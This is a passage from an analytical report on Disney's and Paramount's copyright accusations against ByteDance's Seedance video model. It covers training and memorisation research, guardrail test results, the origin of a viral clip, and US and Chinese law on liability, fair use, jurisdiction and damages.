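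ByteDance's best argument is that companies run tests to find faults. The ban on real faces supports this, because Jimeng acted on Monday, the same day Pan showed the problem. For characters, the argument works against ByteDance. If any character clips came from the trial, each was a warning the company had a chance to see before 12 February, and it went ahead with the official launch anyway.

That matters for Disney's charge that the infringement was wilful, which in the published passages rests on Disney's objections to other companies' products. Viral clips of Marvel characters would have been a warning about Seedance itself, though not one from the copyright owner. There were also complaints in China about the model. Sixth Tone reports that after AI-made fight scenes with the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow spread online, his agent publicly asked whether they were an infringement, but it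 doesn't say whether this was before the launch. ByteDance may not have had time to build a reliable filter for characters in the few days between the first clips and 12 February, but it could have postponed the launch.

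## Were the studios' works built into the model?

ByteDance almost certainly trained Seedance on some pictures or footage of the studios' characters, if only because famous characters are so common online that even a collection of freely licensed photographs contains them. It is much harder to tell whether ByteDance trained on the films themselves, and the company has never listed its sources. The "pirated library" in Disney's letter is a metaphor. Seedance doesn't contain a folder of Disney films, but a model of this kind can retain parts of its training material well enough to reproduce them.

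### How training produces a recognisable character

ByteDance's fullest account of how it builds these models is its technical report on the first version, *Seedance 1.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2025). Seedance 2.0 has a different architecture, so some details have probably changed, but most current video generators use the same basic method.

ByteDance's software cuts long videos into clips of at most 12 seconds. Other programs crop out logos, watermarks and subtitles, and discard clips that are blurry, shaky or harmful. A captioning model then writes a detailed description of each clip, including the action, the camera movement and the appearance of the main characters. ByteDance doesn't say whether its captions name characters, so a caption for a Spider-Man clip might name him or might mention only a man in a red and blue suit. ByteDance also trains the model on still images.

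Video takes up a lot of space, so an encoder compresses each clip before training. In Seedance 1.0, a block 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and four frames long has 16 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. The encoder turns these into 48 numbers, 64 times fewer, and a decoder can turn those numbers back into frames that look much the same.

During training, the software mixes random noise into the compressed clip. The model receives the noisy version and the caption, and in effect predicts the clean clip. The software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that determines what it produces, to make the next prediction a little better. It repeats this across the whole collection. If many clips with "Spider-Man" in the caption show a red and blue suit, black web lines and large white eyes, they all push the weights in the same direction, and the model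 comes to link the name to that look.

To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the prompt as it used captions in training. When the prompt includes "Spider-Man", the weights steer the result towards the red and blue suit. The decoder then produces the frames, and the software does not look up a scene from a film at any point.

Before Seedance 1.0 generates a video, a language model rewrites the user's prompt in the style of the training captions, so a few words can become a long description. The language model was trained separately on text, and it could add details of Spider-Man's costume that the user never typed. Some of what appears on screen may therefore come from written descriptions of the character.

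### When a model retains a near-copy

Memorisation is researchers' term for a model reproducing a particular training item almost exactly. The model's weights contain enough information to rebuild the item, though they do not store it as a file.

The size of the training set and its captions both affect how much a model memorises. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports memorisation in image models trained on small collections, but none detectable in those trained on larger ones. When the researchers added random labels to a set of 50,000 small pictures and trained a model on it, more than 65 percent of the outputs were replicas of training pictures, compared with none without the labels. A label that belongs to only a few pictures apparently helps the model to single them out. Seedance's long captions might have a similar effect, since few would be identical, but a result from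 50,000 tiny pictures may not carry over to a vast collection of video.

A model is also more likely to copy a picture that it processes many times. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) adds that the images models memorised without duplicates tended to be visually simple. A flat cartoon figure like SpongeBob is simpler than a crowded live-action shot, so Paramount's cartoons may be easier to memorise than *The Godfather*.

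Video models can copy in more ways than image models. According to *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024), they sometimes combine a memorised foreground with a memorised background, so a clip can be new as a whole and still consist of copied parts. For *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), researchers tried to provoke copying by prompting open models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in a public video collection. They measured copied motion separately from copied content, since a model could reproduce the choreography of a fight while changing the fighters and the setting.

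For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance grouped clips that looked alike and kept only the best one from each group. This should reduce memorisation, making the model less likely to reproduce a much-copied shot from a trailer. It does little to stop the model from drawing Spider-Man, because he appears in thousands of scenes that are not duplicates of each other.

A memorised shot would be much better evidence for the studios than a new scene with a familiar character. If Seedance produced a shot with the same framing, lighting and movement as one in a Marvel film, the match would be hard to explain unless that footage, or a copy of it, was in the training data. The published passages of the two letters do not compare any shots in this way.

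### Three requests for Spider-Man

If a user types "Spider-Man swings through Manhattan" without uploading anything and the familiar costume appears, the link between the name and the look came from the system. That is good evidence that ByteDance, or whoever trained the language model that handles the prompt, used material about Spider-Man. It doesn't show whether that material was a film, a trailer, a video game or a child's drawing, or whether anyone had licensed it. If Spider-Man doesn't appear, that proves little, because the company may have trained on material about him and blocked his name afterwards.

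Next, the user leaves out the name and asks for a masked acrobat in a red and blue suit who swings between skyscrapers on threads. How much the result proves depends on how much the user described. If the prompt lists the web lines, the white eyes and the spider on the chest, a model could assemble something close to Spider-Man by following instructions. If the prompt mentions only the colours and the threads, and the clip still has the right mask and emblem, those details must have come from the model or from the software that rewrote the prompt. Such a clip is better evidence of a strong association than one made by asking for Spider-Man by name, and it also means a user could get Spider-Man without meaning to.

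Finally, the user uploads a still from a film and asks for the man in it to climb a wall. A good likeness now shows mainly that Seedance can imitate a picture. It could do the same with a costume someone designed this morning. The imitation isn't perfect. *Seedance 2.0* reports that ByteDance's own raters gave the model an average of 3.18 out of 5 for how closely it matched a subject in a reference image, which was the highest score among the models they compared.

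Even when a user uploads a still, details in the clip that the still doesn't show can be evidence of what the model learned in training. If the still shows Spider-Man from the front, and the clip correctly shows the different spider on the back of that costume, the model probably learned that design in training. Similarly, Seedance produced a voice like the video maker Pan Tianhong's from a photograph alone. ByteDance had most likely trained the model on his videos, which are widely available in China, although a voice generated to suit a man of his age and appearance could have resembled his by chance.

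Disney's reported examples don't allow this kind of test, since they came from social media without their prompts or uploads.

### How often models do this

Seedance is one of many models that produce protected characters. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026, including models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Runway. The test covered 201 cartoon characters, superheroes, video game characters, celebrities and company logos. Each had nine prompts, three that named the subject and six that described it without the name, for a total of 1,809. Another AI model then judged whether each picture contained a recognisable character, person or logo.

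Every image model readily produced something recognisable, most of them for 30 to 45 percent of the prompts. When the prompt left out the name, the average was still 27 to 28 percent. For a set of illustrations, the researchers gave each model four prompts about Wonder Woman, two of them without her name. Of the 56 prompts, 40 produced a recognisable Wonder Woman, and the models refused 15 of the others.

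More popular subjects turned up 1.7 times as often as less popular ones. This would be expected if models draw a character better when the training data contains more pictures of it, and it suggests that the studios' most valuable characters are also the hardest to keep out.

The percentages are rough because the AI judge was right only 67.7 percent of the time on a separate set of labelled pictures, and it tended to find characters that weren't there. The accuracy and other scores that Hoag and colleagues report imply that it raised a false alarm on nearly half of the labelled pictures that didn't contain the subject. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower in the main test, or the overall figures would have been higher, but the size of the error in those figures is unknown.

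Hoag and colleagues mostly work for Sony, whose film studio also sent ByteDance a letter. They didn't test Seedance or Seedream. Their results make it very plausible that ByteDance's models can produce famous characters from text alone, but they don't show how often Seedance does so or where any of the developers got their pictures.

### Why a likeness doesn't identify the source

A model can learn to draw a character without any of the studio's own films. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) reports results from CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures whose Creative Commons licences let other people reuse them. Given the prompt "SpongeBob SquarePants", the model drew SpongeBob. It also produced recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader.

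Alkhatib and colleagues say the model could draw SpongeBob although he was absent from its training data. That is doubtful, since their appendix shows a picture of Spider-Man from the same dataset. A more ordinary explanation is that people photograph costumes, toys and murals and release the photographs under a free licence. They can license the photograph but not the character in it. A model can therefore learn what Spider-Man looks like even from a dataset in which every picture has a free licence.

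The study gives examples but no rate. The examples are still enough to refute the idea that a recognisable SpongeBob proves someone copied the series. They also complicate Paramount's demand that ByteDance remove Paramount's content from its systems, because ByteDance could delete every episode, retrain from scratch and still have a model that draws SpongeBob. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on what a model produces, for example by guaranteeing that infringing content appears in no more than 5 percent of outputs. Such a limit would not address the studios' complaint about training.

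CommonCanvas helps ByteDance less than it may seem to, because Seedance makes video with sound. A photograph of a toy can teach a model SpongeBob's shape and colours, but not his laugh or the way he runs. Paramount describes Seedance's outputs as "audibly" indistinguishable, which would imply that the model can reproduce those from a typed name. If it can, it most likely learned them from recordings of the show or very good imitations. The recordings could be full episodes, trailers or short extracts that fans had posted online. Paramount would own the copyright in most of that material, whoever uploaded it, so the exact source matters more to whether "pirated" is accurate than to whether ByteDance used Paramount's work.

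### What ByteDance has disclosed

ByteDance's account of its training data has become shorter with each version of Seedance. For the first model, ByteDance Seed wrote that it "prioritizes ethically and legally sourced content from diverse public and licensed repositories". It named none of the repositories and didn't say how many videos it had collected.

This sentence is loose enough that the company could prioritise lawful material and still use other material. "Public" could mean in the public domain, or it could mean anything that people can watch online without paying, which would include Marvel's official trailers. ByteDance wanted the collection to cover documentaries, animation and many artistic styles, and it may have bought licences for some of this material.

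The filters ByteDance describes for harmful material cover pornography, violence, child exploitation and nudity. A diagram also includes "compliance prescreening" of the sources, but the company does not explain what it screened for. It does not describe a check for copyrighted characters anywhere.

ByteDance says it crops out logos and watermarks because they can add noise or bias to the training data, and a company could crop properly licensed footage for the same reason. But cropping also removes a clue that could help the studios. These marks often identify the owner, and a model trained on watermarked footage sometimes draws a garbled version of the watermark, which can show where the footage came from.

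ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (December 2025) described how video with sound was selected and captioned but no longer mentioned where the material came from. The *Seedance 2.0* paper of April 2026 has no section on training data. ByteDance called the architecture "sparse" in its launch announcement, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the details of the architecture, the number of weights, the training methods and the data as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much the model could memorise.

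The letters may have made ByteDance more cautious, and the company avoided answering when Information Age asked about copyrighted works in February. But the letters can't fully explain its silence, because it had stopped describing its sources two months before the studios wrote.

ByteDance writes in the *Seedance 2.0* paper that, when editing video, the model produces "more accurate results for well-known IP references" than its rivals. In the Chinese entertainment business, IP (intellectual property) commonly means a popular character or franchise. ByteDance's evaluators evidently tried the model on such characters and counted a close match as a strength. A model that had learned a character in training would have an advantage in that test, since it could fill in what the reference didn't show. But the paper doesn't name the characters, and they may have been ones that ByteDance had permission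 to use or that nobody owns, such as the Monkey King.

### Was there a reference video behind the Cruise–Pitt clip?

It is still unclear what went into the most famous Seedance clip. Deseret News took Ruairi Robinson's remark about a two-line prompt to mean that Seedance had made the whole scene from those two lines alone, but Robinson didn't say that in his post. Seedance users can attach reference files to a written prompt, so someone who uploaded a video and two photographs and typed two lines could describe the result in the same words.

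Aron Peterson, who found the matching green-screen footage, suspected this. In a passage from *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham* that appears in Redmond (2026), he called it a "bog standard video to video workflow" and said that Seedance's website had used the same footage to demonstrate an anime-style fight. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* couldn't find the footage there. Some links led to error pages, and the reporter thought the reference videos might be behind a paywall. Peterson published a comparison of the two fights, so anyone can check whether the movements match.

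His other arguments are weaker. He thought someone must have generated a separate clip for each camera angle and joined them, but Seedance 2.0 can produce several shots in one go. He also pointed out that some punches clearly miss, as they do when stuntmen avoid hurting each other, and argued that this shouldn't happen in a purely AI-made video. But a model trained on staged fights could easily reproduce those misses. If anything, the missed punches suggest that staged fights were in the training data, though not whose.

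Hoag and colleagues provide some indirect support for Peterson. In their tests, image models reproduced celebrities less often than any other kind of subject, although the models refused relatively few of those requests. A user who wanted two convincing film stars would therefore have had a good reason to upload photographs. But most of the prompts left out the subject's name, and Wonder Woman's costume is much easier to describe in words than an actor's face.

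Redmond goes too far in writing that Seedance "faked the results" to build hype. Peterson's evidence is about how the clip was made, and doesn't show that ByteDance arranged for Robinson to post it or told him what to say about it.

If Peterson is right, the clip, like the uploaded still of Spider-Man, shows that Seedance is very good at imitation but reveals little about what ByteDance trained it on. If Robinson supplied only two lines of text, the model must have learned both actors' faces, and it might have matched the choreography by memorising the stunt footage. But that footage apparently came from ByteDance's own demonstration, so even then the clip wouldn't show that the company had trained the model on a Paramount or Disney film.

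## Would the accusations succeed in court?

No court has ruled on Disney's or Paramount's accusations against ByteDance, but US judges have ruled on many similar ones. Those rulings suggest the studios could show fairly easily that Seedance videos copy their characters. It would be harder to show that ByteDance did this copying in the United States, because in February 2026 the company officially offered the model only in China. The claim about training is even less certain, because US judges disagree about whether fair use covers training, and US law may not apply if ByteDance trained the model abroad.

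### Do the videos copy protected characters?

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out its test for whether copyright protects a character in *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about Batmobile replicas. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in the Hailuo case, the studios' suit against the Chinese company MiniMax, found that dozens of characters in the complaint met this standard.

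Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob should easily qualify for copyright protection, but some characters do not. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the Moodsters, colour-coded creatures who each stand for an emotion, partly because their looks and names had changed so much between versions. Disney won that case, defending its film *Inside Out*, which also has colour-coded emotions. Human characters without a distinctive costume can be harder to protect than cartoons. Still, a California judge protected the main characters of the *Rocky* films in 1989, so Paramount would have a good case for Vito Corleone.

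Next, the studio has to show that the clip is substantially similar to its work. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge first compares specific features and leaves out ideas that anyone may use. A hero who climbs walls is an idea, while Spider-Man's mask, web pattern and emblem are protected expression. If enough protected features match, a jury decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the works similar overall. A clip of an acrobat in plain red and blue might not be similar enough, but a clip of a recognisable Spider-Man almost certainly would be.

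This claim doesn't depend on whether ByteDance trained the model on the films. Someone who copies Spider-Man from a photograph of a costume still copies Spider-Man, so a training set of freely licensed photographs would not be a defence.

ByteDance could argue that the clips last only 15 seconds and tell new stories. That argument failed for Honda in 1995, when a judge in Los Angeles blocked a television commercial in which an elegant hero and his companion drove a sports car to escape a villain. The commercial never called the hero James Bond, but the judge found that it probably infringed the Bond films.

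Some clips may be fair use, especially parodies that make fun of the original. A simple crossover is less likely to qualify. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence for a book that put the crew of *Star Trek* into rhymes and drawings imitating Dr. Seuss. Paramount also defeated the defence in a suit over *Axanar*, a *Star Trek* fan film.

Paramount's other legal theories look weaker. It would struggle to show the confusion needed for a trademark claim, since many people shared the clips because an AI had made them. Unfair competition claims often fail when they merely repeat a copyright complaint. In 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed such claims by newspapers against Microsoft and OpenAI, while letting their main copyright claims go forward.

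### Does ByteDance or the user make the copy?

ByteDance's best defence on outputs is that its users make them. To win a claim of direct infringement, a copyright owner must show that the defendant did the copying itself. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that it isn't enough to run a system that copies automatically at a customer's command. In the usual comparison, a copy shop owns the photocopier, but the customer who brings in a novel and presses the button makes the copy.

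The studios can reply that a copy shop doesn't supply the works its customers copy. Justice Antonin Scalia drew this distinction in a 2014 dissent, where he accepted the copy-shop rule but thought video-on-demand services were different because they choose the films on offer, even though customers start the playback.

A court might reach different answers for different Seedance clips. When a user types "Spider-Man" and uploads nothing, ByteDance's system supplies the character's whole appearance, so the company looks more like the video service. When a user uploads a still from a film, the company looks more like the copy shop.

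In the MiniMax suit, the studios stressed that Hailuo's videos often contained costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt hadn't mentioned. This is a good answer to the claim that the user does the copying, since users can hardly have contributed details they never asked for.

According to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), MiniMax's Singapore affiliate, Nanonoble, also objected to the studios' evidence. It argued that Disney had generated 52 of the videos itself and that an owner cannot infringe its own copyright. The objection has some force, because a test run by the owner is not infringement by someone else. But Loeb & Loeb report that the judge accepted samples made by the studios' lawyers as plausible evidence that Hailuo readily produces infringing images. Disney could run the same kind of test on Seedance and keep the prompts.

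Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge let the direct and secondary claims proceed on 22 May 2026. A New York judge had earlier allowed a similar claim against OpenAI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he held that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's outputs substantially similar to the authors' books. Neither judge decided that the AI company had infringed.

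### Is ByteDance responsible for what users do?

If a court decides that users make the copies, the studios will have to prove that ByteDance is secondarily liable for what those users did. On 25 March 2026, about six weeks after the letters, the Supreme Court made one form of secondary liability, contributory liability, much harder to prove.

The case concerned Cox Communications, an internet provider whose customers had shared pirated music. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The music companies argued that Cox had done too little in response. All nine justices ruled for Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion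 as stating that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient".

The owner must instead prove that the company intended the infringement. According to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, the owner can do this only by showing that the company encouraged people to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* shows that Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but did not join the majority's reasoning.

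The Cox ruling makes the studios' letters much less useful for a contributory claim. Disney told ByteDance about specific videos of specific characters, but Cox had received far more notices and still won. Seedance also has many lawful uses, from advertising to original short films, so the studios would struggle to show that ByteDance tailored it to infringement and would need evidence that the company encouraged users to infringe.

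The studios had evidence that MiniMax encouraged infringement. According to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), MiniMax's advertisements featured the studios' characters, and it sponsored tutorials that showed people how to make clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". The contributory claim survived for this reason, two months after the Cox ruling. Published accounts of Seedance's launch mention no similar campaign. The closest thing is a remark in ByteDance's technical paper about how accurately the model handles "well-known IP references", but few users read technical papers, and praising a model's accuracy isn't the same as inviting people to infringe.

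The same dispute is under way in the case against Midjourney, a US company. Disney and Universal sued it over its image generator in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued that September. After the Cox ruling, Midjourney asked the court to narrow the case. The studios replied in August 2026 that Midjourney was misreading the ruling, which they said still allowed claims that a company had intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

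The studios are right that the Supreme Court left room for claims that a company promoted infringement, but they still have to prove that it did. They can also argue that Cox carried data between computers without creating any of it, whereas an AI company's model produces the picture. That difference matters more to direct infringement than to intent, so it may persuade a judge that Midjourney itself did the copying, but it doesn't make it any easier to hold Midjourney liable for its users' infringement.

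The studios have a better case for vicarious liability. A company is vicariously liable when it has the right and ability to control an infringement and profits directly from it, even if it didn't intend the infringement. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the Supreme Court took up only contributory liability in the Cox case, so the older rules on vicarious liability still apply.

ByteDance has a lot of control over Seedance. It runs the model on its own computers, can refuse prompts, and in February barred realistic faces from uploads within a day, whereas an internet provider can do little except disconnect a customer. The studios would also have to show a direct financial benefit, for example that people bought credits because Seedance could produce famous characters. Vicarious claims can fail for lack of detail. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026),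 a judge dismissed authors' vicarious claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA because they had alleged neither control nor direct benefit, but allowed them to try again.

### Is training on the films fair use?

ByteDance's main defence for any copying in training would be fair use, which a judge decides by weighing four factors together.

| Factor | ByteDance's best argument | The studios' best argument |
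|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Training a model serves a different purpose from showing a film | Seedance is commercial and makes entertainment, as the studios do |
| Nature of the original work | Judges rarely give this factor much weight | Films and cartoons are highly creative, so they get strong protection |
| Amount copied | A model needs complete examples, and users don't receive the films | ByteDance copied whole works |
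| Effect on the market | A 15-second clip doesn't replace a film | Clips replace licensed uses of the characters |

The arguments about the amount copied assume that ByteDance had the films.

The purpose and market factors usually matter most, and judges have disagreed about both. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies two days apart. William Alsup held that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, could train its models on books it had bought and scanned, because training served a very different purpose from the books themselves. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced enough evidence of market harm. He stressed that his ruling did not make all such training lawful, and he thought large numbers of competing AI-made works could often harm the market for the originals.

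Both rulings help ByteDance less than their outcomes suggest. The authors suing Anthropic did not claim that its chatbot gave users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that such a claim would have made it a different case. Meta's model could produce only tiny extracts. If Seedance produces a recognisable SpongeBob on request, the studios can argue that it gives users the same expression that ByteDance took.

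A ruling against Ross Intelligence is worse for AI companies. Ross used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, upheld the result in September 2026. An appeals court's ruling carries more weight than a trial judge's, but a California court wouldn't have to follow this one. The case is also a poor match for Seedance because Ross's tool found existing text instead of generating anything new.

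A central disagreement among judges is whether unpaid licence fees count as market harm. The studios would say they do, because ByteDance should have paid for a training licence. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of argument. Chhabria considered it circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law required one. Bibas, by contrast, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data.

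The studios could avoid the circular argument by relying on a market that already exists. They license their characters for games, advertisements and toys, and in December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora. An unlicensed generator that offers the same characters competes with such deals. I think this would be the biggest difference between a suit over Seedance and the book cases, and it favours the studios.

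The source of the films could be just as important. Alsup allowed training on purchased books but held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and another judge had approved the deal by July 2026. If Disney meant by "pirated library" that ByteDance downloaded films from pirate sites, and could prove it, ByteDance might lose on the downloading even if it won on the training.

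In a similar case already in progress, makers of adult films accuse Meta of downloading their films through a file-sharing network to train its video generator, Movie Gen, and other models. They cite "non-human patterns" in the downloads as a sign that automated scripts downloaded the films. In June 2026, *Order Denying Meta's motion to dismiss* (Lee, 2026) allowed the case to proceed.

The studios would need ByteDance's training data to prove any of this, and a court can order a company to disclose such data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used for versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. ByteDance would probably resist disclosure more than Midjourney. Chinese law forbids companies from giving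 data stored in China to a foreign court without government approval, although US judges sometimes order them to do so anyway.

### Does US law reach Seedance?

ByteDance could argue that a US court has no power over the company, or that US copyright law doesn't cover what it did in China. It would probably lose the first argument. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in the MiniMax case found that the defendants had sufficient connections with the United States because they had applied to register "MINIMAX" as a US trademark. ByteDance has stronger connections, including a US subsidiary, ByteDance Inc. The studios would still have to show which company in the group trained the model and which ran the service, because suing the subsidiary doesn't automatically make the group's Chinese companies part of the case.

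ByteDance's argument about copyright law is much stronger. In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that the US Copyright Act doesn't apply to infringement that takes place entirely abroad. If ByteDance copied the films onto servers in China and trained the model there, the studios may have no US claim over the training, even if it wasn't fair use.

AI Law Wiki reports that Nanonoble raised this defence in the MiniMax case. *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) notes that the judge let the claims about training and outputs go forward, but Loeb & Loeb's account mentions no decision on whether US law covers training in China. MiniMax's lawyers can therefore raise the defence again once the parties have gathered evidence about where the training took place.

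The studios might reply that the trained model contains copies of their works, so that anyone who runs it on a US server copies them there. Courts in Europe have split on a similar argument. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. That month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty Images, which brought the London case, had already dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain.

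For outputs, it matters where people received them. Telewizja Polska, Poland's public broadcaster, streamed programmes from Poland to viewers in the United States although another company held the North American rights. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this infringed US copyright because the programmes appeared on American screens. On that reasoning, ByteDance could infringe US copyright by sending a clip of Grogu from a server in China to a user in Chicago.

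But ByteDance did not officially offer Seedance in Chicago in February 2026. The Polish broadcaster had deliberately removed its block on American viewers, whereas foreign users of Seedance had to get around ByteDance's restrictions or go through another service. The studios would need evidence that ByteDance knowingly served US users or left these workarounds open. A US launch would largely remove this obstacle for clips made afterward.

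The clips spread widely on US platforms, where US law covers copying and public performance. This is the conduct that most clearly happened in the United States, but it is also the conduct for which ByteDance is least directly responsible. Users posted the clips, mostly on sites such as X that ByteDance doesn't own, and the company has only a minority stake in TikTok's US business. To hold ByteDance responsible for those posts, the studios would generally have to rely on secondary liability, which the Cox ruling made harder to establish.

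MiniMax was an easier target than ByteDance. It offered Hailuo in the United States, allegedly advertised it there with the studios' characters, and kept the service running after they sent it a letter. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards within days and later signed the August agreement with the MPA. The MiniMax ruling shows that a Chinese AI company can't count on getting out of an American lawsuit early, but a suit over the February clips might not have gone as well for the studios.

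### The YouTube suit

ByteDance is already defending a US lawsuit over training data. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the h3h3 comedy channels, and other YouTube creators accuse ByteDance Inc. of scraping videos to train AI models such as MagicVideo, an earlier video generator. On 2 October 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the suit, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

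The creators' only claim is that ByteDance violated Section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. They do not claim copyright infringement. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that Corley found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. She did not decide that ByteDance had done so, or that training on the videos was unlawful.

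The case depends on whether the lock at issue keeps people from seeing a work or only from copying it. The Act makes it illegal to break the first kind. Breaking the second kind is not in itself illegal, but selling tools for doing so is, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) explains.

In its brief of 27 August, ByteDance (2026) argued that YouTube's measures belong in the second category, since anyone can watch the videos for free. The measures include a changing code that hides the address of the video file and the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. The creators answer that viewers get access through YouTube's player, and that ByteDance had to defeat the measures to reach the files any other way. ByteDance also argued that the creators' losses came from copying and training, not from the circumvention itself. It pointed out that downloading a video with software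 doesn't take away a human viewer or an advertising payment.

Other judges have allowed similar suits over video AI to proceed against Snap and the AI video company Runway, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. But in December 2025 a judge dismissed such a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). Ziff Davis had relied on a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away, but the file doesn't block them.

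Disney and Paramount could make the same kind of claim if ByteDance took their trailers or episodes from a protected site. They might then avoid a fair use defence, which would be a big advantage. ByteDance complained in its brief that a claim based only on circumvention would deny it the chance to argue fair use, which it called "critical in AI copyright litigation". The Act also provides for damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, so a million proven acts would cost at least $200 million. But the YouTube suit is about different models and different owners' videos, so it provides no direct evidence that ByteDance trained Seedance 2.0 on Hollywood films.

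### What have Chinese courts decided?

The studios could also sue in China, which would solve the territorial problem. International copyright treaties require China to protect foreign works, and Chinese courts have already ruled against AI services over Ultraman, a Japanese television hero.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that a website had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character Ultraman by producing pictures of him when users typed his name. It ordered the website to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and to filter prompts so that ordinary requests no longer produced him. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the website used another company's model and had not trained it.

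That reasoning could help Disney, because the court held the service responsible for the picture even though a user had asked for it. ByteDance trained Seedance itself, so it could not rely on the website's defense about the training data.

A case in Hangzhou more closely resembles a user uploading a reference picture. Users of an AI platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained small add-on models with them and shared those models. The court held that the platform had not infringed directly but had helped its users infringe. It awarded 30,000 yuan, about $4,100, and a higher court upheld the decision in December 2024. The judges reasoned that the platform should have noticed such a famous character and taken precautions. Under the Cox ruling, a US court would require proof of intent instead.

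The Hangzhou judges were more tolerant of training. They suggested that using works as training data could be reasonable if the developer wasn't trying to reproduce the works' original expression and didn't unreasonably harm their owners. Chinese trial and appeal rulings don't bind other courts the way US appeals court rulings do, so the studios couldn't be sure of the same result. The awards were also tiny, and an order to filter Disney's characters would have been worth far more to the company than the money.

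### How much could the studios win?

Statutory damages, which require no proof of actual loss, depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of clips. A thousand videos copying the same *SpongeBob* episode would count as infringing one work.

If Paramount proved infringement of one registered work from each of the seven franchises in its letter, it could normally receive between $5,250 (7 × $750) and $210,000 (7 × $30,000), or up to $1.05 million (7 × $150,000) if the infringement was wilful. Even the highest figure would be trivial for a company of ByteDance's size.

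A television series can greatly increase the total damages, because the Ninth Circuit treats each episode as a separate work if it has economic value of its own. In one case, a television station owner broadcast 440 episodes without a licence. A judge awarded $8.8 million, and after the owner won the right to a jury trial, the jury awarded $31.68 million, or $72,000 per episode. If Paramount proved that ByteDance had wilfully copied 300 registered episodes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, the maximum for that series alone would be $45 million (300 × $150,000).

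Paramount would find it difficult to count episodes this way from outputs. A new clip of SpongeBob copies the character, and ByteDance could reasonably argue that it infringes one work, not every episode in which he appears. If ByteDance had copied all 300 episodes for training, the count would be much easier to defend. The largest sums therefore depend on the training claim, which is the most vulnerable to a fair use defense and to the limits of US law abroad.

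The owner of a US work must normally register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. To get statutory damages, the owner must usually have registered it before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Major studios routinely register their films and episodes, so these requirements should be a small problem for Disney and Paramount.

The biggest awards have been so large because they covered many works. Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* that a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out that sum before the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, but the verdict shows how much a jury can award when a case covers thousands of works.

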